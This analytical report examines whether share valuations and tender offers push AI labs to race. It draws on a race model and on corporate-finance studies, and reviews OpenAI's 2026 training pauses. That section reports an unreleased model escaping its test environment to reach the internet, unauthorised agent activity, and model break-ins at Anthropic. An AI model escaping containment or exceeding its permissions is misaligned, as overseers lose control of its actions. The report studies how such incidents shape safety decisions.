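The argument that a shareholder override weakens the trust is stronger when a safety measure is expensive and the danger is uncertain. Fried and Reiter may be right that investors would leave a guardian alone in an obvious emergency. But the directors may have to decide whether to release a model after ambiguous test results, when shareholders can sincerely believe a delay is unreasonable. A guardian who expects to be overruled in that situation has a reason to approve the release.

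Fried and Reiter's list of guarded companies does not include xAI or two start-ups led by former OpenAI executives, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. At labs without a guardian, a promise to put safety first depends on the people who control the company. Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two labs will do the public much good, because other labs can take up any profitable project that a guarded lab gives up.

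## Does pressure to reach a valuation speed up the race between labs?

Pressure to reach a valuation probably speeds up the race a little, mostly when a lab is about to sell shares or go public. A high share price gives staff and investors more to lose if a rival overtakes their lab, and managers of ordinary companies tend to cut long-term spending around the time they can sell stock. But the labs would compete hard even if nobody could resell shares, because they need customers and money for computing power. OpenAI also paused training twice in 2026 while it was planning to go public.

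### How a resale price becomes a target

Suppose a lab's shares resell at a $1 trillion valuation. Employees value their shares at that price, recruiters quote it to candidates, and investors in the next funding round know that others have paid it. If the lab then raises money at $700 billion, everyone who bought or accepted shares at the higher price has lost 30%. Some earlier investors may also have anti-dilution rights, which give them extra shares when the company later issues stock for less than they paid. Those extra shares reduce the percentage of the company that staff and other common shareholders own.

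A lower share price also makes hiring more expensive. Suppose the lab has promised a researcher 40,000 shares at $100 each, worth $4 million. If the price falls to $70, the grant is worth $2.8 million. To match a rival that still offers $4 million, the lab has to add about 17,000 shares, and it may have to do the same for everyone else it hired at the higher price.

The resale price isn't a firm minimum. Anthropic's May 2026 funding round was priced close to April's private trades, but SoftBank bought Uber shares well below the previous round's price, and Facebook listed below the price of its last private trades.

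Revenue and new models raise the share price. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing and attributes partly to competition from OpenAI's Astra models. At that growth rate, a two-week delay leaves revenue about 6% lower on any given date. If buyers pay a fixed multiple of current revenue, the share price is also 6% lower, which matters a great deal to someone selling that week. Someone who plans to hold the shares for ten years gets the same profits two weeks later, which reduces the present value of those profits by about 0.4% at a discount rate of 10% a year.

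The financial pressure to hurry therefore comes mainly from people who want to sell their shares on a particular date, and it exists only if buyers judge the lab by its current revenue. Long-term holders also lose money if customers switch to a rival during the delay and never return, but they would lose it even if nobody could resell shares.

Documented cases of this pressure mostly involve new capital. *Anthropic's S-1*, a pre-listing account of the company by the share broker Augment, reports that Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of it payable only when Anthropic reaches certain milestones. These would give Anthropic a reason to hurry if they concern revenue or new models, but would mainly tie it to a supplier if they concern using Amazon's chips. Before the listing, PitchBook planned to lower one of its scores for Anthropic unless the prospectus showed a credible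 plan for buying computing power from several suppliers after 2029. Investors who look for such a plan push a lab to sign large contracts, which it then needs more revenue to pay for.

Labs also compete for the same investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that investors would compare Anthropic's finances with OpenAI's, and suggested that some might pay less for Anthropic because it has to balance their interests against a public purpose. But Altman's $1 trillion target for OpenAI, the most clearly reported valuation target, was a reason to wait.

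There seem to be no published figures on whether researchers move to a rival lab when its shares rise. Jan Leike moved to Anthropic for reasons of safety.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

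A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

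Suppose lab A has a capability of 0.9, lab B has 0.6, both labs know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.3, and B can match that only by cutting its own safety to 0.3. Winning would give B a 30% chance of a payoff of 1, which is worth 0.3. Letting A win gives B a 60% chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is also worth 0.3. B gains nothing by racing, so A can stay at 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If A were any safer, B would prefer to overtake it.

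The leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, capped at 1. If B's capability were 0.8, the gap would be 0.1, so A's safety would fall to 0.2 and the risk would rise to 80%. If the gap stayed at 0.3 but enmity rose to 1, the risk would be 70%.

The result also depends on what the labs know. The table shows the average risk of disaster with two labs, calculated from the paper's formulas.

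| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | Labs know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Labs are always safest when they know nothing about capability. A lab that knows it is weak can win only by taking large risks, so it has more reason to take them than a lab that doesn't know its position. If labs also learn their rival's capability, the risk rises when skill matters a lot (µ = 2). When skill matters less, the risk stays the same at high enmity and falls at low enmity. More competitors usually increase the danger. For example, a third lab would raise the last figure in the top row from 67% to 75%.

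Real labs have some idea of their own abilities, so the last two columns are probably the most relevant. But Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that a team can know its resources well and still not know how hard the remaining problem is. In that case the first column partly applies, and there any reliable news about capability raises the risk.

The model leaves out much of what restrains a lab. It has one race, one winner and one kind of accident, but real labs release models every few months and can lose customers after a small failure. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objects that developers' systems may need some safety to be effective at all. If so, cutting safety would not always make a lab faster.

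The paper doesn't discuss share prices, but they could affect enmity. An employee with $10 million in one lab's shares could lose most of it if a rival wins, and a higher valuation increases the potential loss. Resale can also reduce enmity. An employee who sells half of those shares and buys a broad index fund has less to lose, and an investor who owns equal stakes in both labs may hardly care which one wins.

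### Do share prices tell labs how their rivals are doing?

Labs might treat a rival's share price as news about its models, though nobody seems to have tested this. Some people who trade the shares know about work the lab has not yet released, so a sudden rise in the price could make a rival suspect a breakthrough.

In practice, the share price is a poor guide to capability. Anthropic's implied valuation reached about $1.4 trillion in September 2026, far above OpenAI's, in a quarter when Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical use. A rival that relied on the share price would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic's models were ahead. It could have learned more by testing those models, which were public, or by hiring one of Anthropic's researchers.

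A high share price is evidence that a rival can raise money. A lab worth $1 trillion can raise $100 billion by issuing shares worth a tenth of its value, and turn that money into computing power a year or two later. In the model, this news is dangerous if the leader learns from it that a rival is catching up. If the news shows that the leader is pulling away, the rival has less reason to take risks and the leader can be more cautious.

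### Does tradable stock make managers short-sighted?

There is good evidence that it does in ordinary companies, though the effects are sometimes small. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, looked at when the stock and options of American chief executives vested. Companies mostly set these dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to depend on the company's opportunities in a particular quarter.

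The study covered 26,724 company-quarters between 2006 and 2010. When a chief executive had one standard deviation more equity vesting in a quarter, annualized growth in spending on research and equipment was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets. That is 11% of the average rate of investment, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. Companies were also more likely to publish optimistic earnings forecasts in those quarters, and chief executives tended to sell shares just afterwards.

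These cuts may have got rid of wasteful projects, but Edmans and colleagues found no other sign of a drive for efficiency, such as lower operating costs. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, explains that the earlier study could not use long-run share returns to settle the question because many other decisions affect those returns.

A tender offer resembles a vesting date because managers know roughly when they will be able to sell. But investors in AI labs reward spending on computing power, so managers who want a higher share price have little reason to cut it. They are more likely to cut safety research that customers never see. The chief executives in the study also had about seven times as much unvested equity as was vesting in the quarter, which gave them a reason to avoid lasting damage. Anthropic's founders have an even stronger reason, since they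 sold only about 1.4% of their stakes in the IPO.

Bernstein's comparison of companies that completed an IPO with companies that withdrew one suggests that listing has a larger effect. Because the two groups might have differed for other reasons, the study used movements in the Nasdaq index just after each filing to isolate the effect of listing. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but should have little direct effect on the quality of its later research.

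Andrews (2013), in a summary for Stanford's business school, reports that patents from the companies that went public fell in quality by about 40% over five years, measured by how often other patents cited them. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave, and the patents of those who stayed fell 48% in quality. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that pressure from investors was part of the cause. In a 2011 draft, Bernstein found no change in the number of patents, so the companies were still inventing but had moved to more conventional projects.

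AI labs go through these changes in a different order. Their staff can get rich through tender offers while the lab is still private, so inventors may lose some motivation years before a listing. Pressure from public investors comes later, and Anthropic's founders can resist much of it because they control most of the general vote. More conventional research would have mixed effects on safety, because a lab might attempt fewer dangerous new capabilities but might also give up open-ended work on how to control its models.

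*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed and private American companies of similar size in the same industries. The data on private companies covered more than 400,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011. Private companies invested more, and their investment was about four times as responsive to new opportunities. The difference in responsiveness disappeared for listed companies whose share prices did not react to earnings news, as expected if it came from managers trying to please the stock market.

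Asker and colleagues assumed that private companies face less short-term pressure because their shares are hard to sell and a few owners hold most of them. This description fitted Anthropic poorly before its listing, and it still fits OpenAI poorly. Both had thousands of staff with equity, regular share sales and a widely reported price. Such a lab probably faces more short-term pressure than the private companies in the study. It probably faces less than the listed ones because it doesn't have to publish earnings every quarter.

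### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A high valuation can help a lab pay for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If such monitoring cost $2 billion, a lab worth $1 trillion could raise the money by issuing shares worth 0.2% of its value, while a lab worth $100 billion would have to issue 2%. The same cheap capital can pay for larger training runs, so a high valuation helps safety only if the lab spends some of the money on it.

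OpenAI did accept delays that year. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI said its new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

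KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that a configuration error let the research model behind the second pause reach the internet. OpenAI added safeguards before it resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, so OpenAI had resumed training before every problem was solved.

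OpenAI also delayed a product, the model GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI had made some of the new precautions routine. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes training without internet access and a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

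A company that cared only about its next valuation would probably have done less. But the pauses may have hurt OpenAI's business less than they appeared to, because chips that were not training a model may have been useful for serving customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

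OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to be careful. It had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, and it announced the delay of GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Another break-in could have damaged a future IPO more than a few weeks' delay, so even a board that cared only about the share price might have approved the pauses. The pauses show that a lab planning to go public can slow down after a visible failure, but not that it would slow down when the danger is harder to see.

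### Why the labs want to slow down together

Siddiqui reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Under such an agreement, a lab could slow down without losing customers to a faster rival. Its share price would also fall less, because investors would have no faster lab to move their money to. OpenAI gives up very little by announcing the proposal unless the other labs accept it.

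Anthropic takes a similar position. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company promises to let outside evaluators work inside it but refuses to slow development unless the whole industry does. Anthropic also describes automating AI research as central to its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In terms of the race model, Anthropic is telling investors that it expects other labs to take the risk if it doesn't.

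That statement is weaker evidence than it seems, since companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that these include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that lists everything that could go wrong will include falling behind. But automating research is also part of Anthropic's plan, and its new shareholders bought their shares after reading about it.

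When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic was three months from listing and was disclosing break-ins by its own models, while OpenAI was putting off its IPO. The lab closer to an IPO didn't pause, as one would expect if an IPO creates pressure to keep going. But with only two labs, differences in their safeguards or in the seriousness of the incidents could explain this just as well.

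Anthropic and OpenAI both hold back some models. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), published five days after Anthropic listed, reports that many employees at the two companies doubt that their strongest internal models can be released safely. The labs give up revenue by not selling these models, so pressure for a higher valuation has not forced them to release every model. They still build such models, however, and Axios noted in August that neither company was stopping development, even though both had signed a joint letter about "pacing" it.

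### How much of the pressure comes from resale?

Computing costs are a much larger source of pressure than tender offers. Anthropic's contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, about 13 times what its staff sold in the 2026 tender offer. A lab that can't pay for computing power has to stop training, whereas cancelling a tender offer upsets employees and may lead some to leave.

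Labs would also keep competing for customers if their shares couldn't be resold. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose price depends on much more than AI. DeepMind has no separate valuation to defend, yet Google competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for the same customers. This suggests that a lab doesn't need its own share price to join the race, although having one may still affect how quickly it develops AI.

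The effect of a listing is hard to separate from the effect of resale, because high private prices raise expectations for the IPO. A listed company reports quarterly results and has a share price that everyone can see each day. It also has to disclose serious problems to investors, which resale alone does not require. If trading in private shares has its own effect, that effect should be strongest in the weeks before a tender offer, when staff and managers are about to sell but the public cannot see the company's accounts.

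Researchers could look for that effect by comparing model releases, safety tests and disclosures in those weeks with the rest of the year, much as Edmans and colleagues did with vesting dates. The labs would have to publish the dates on which they set the price and closed each sale. OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from its staff in August 2026, the same month it announced the first pause, so the sale evidently did not prevent the announcement. But because OpenAI was the buyer, it had no outside investor to deter.
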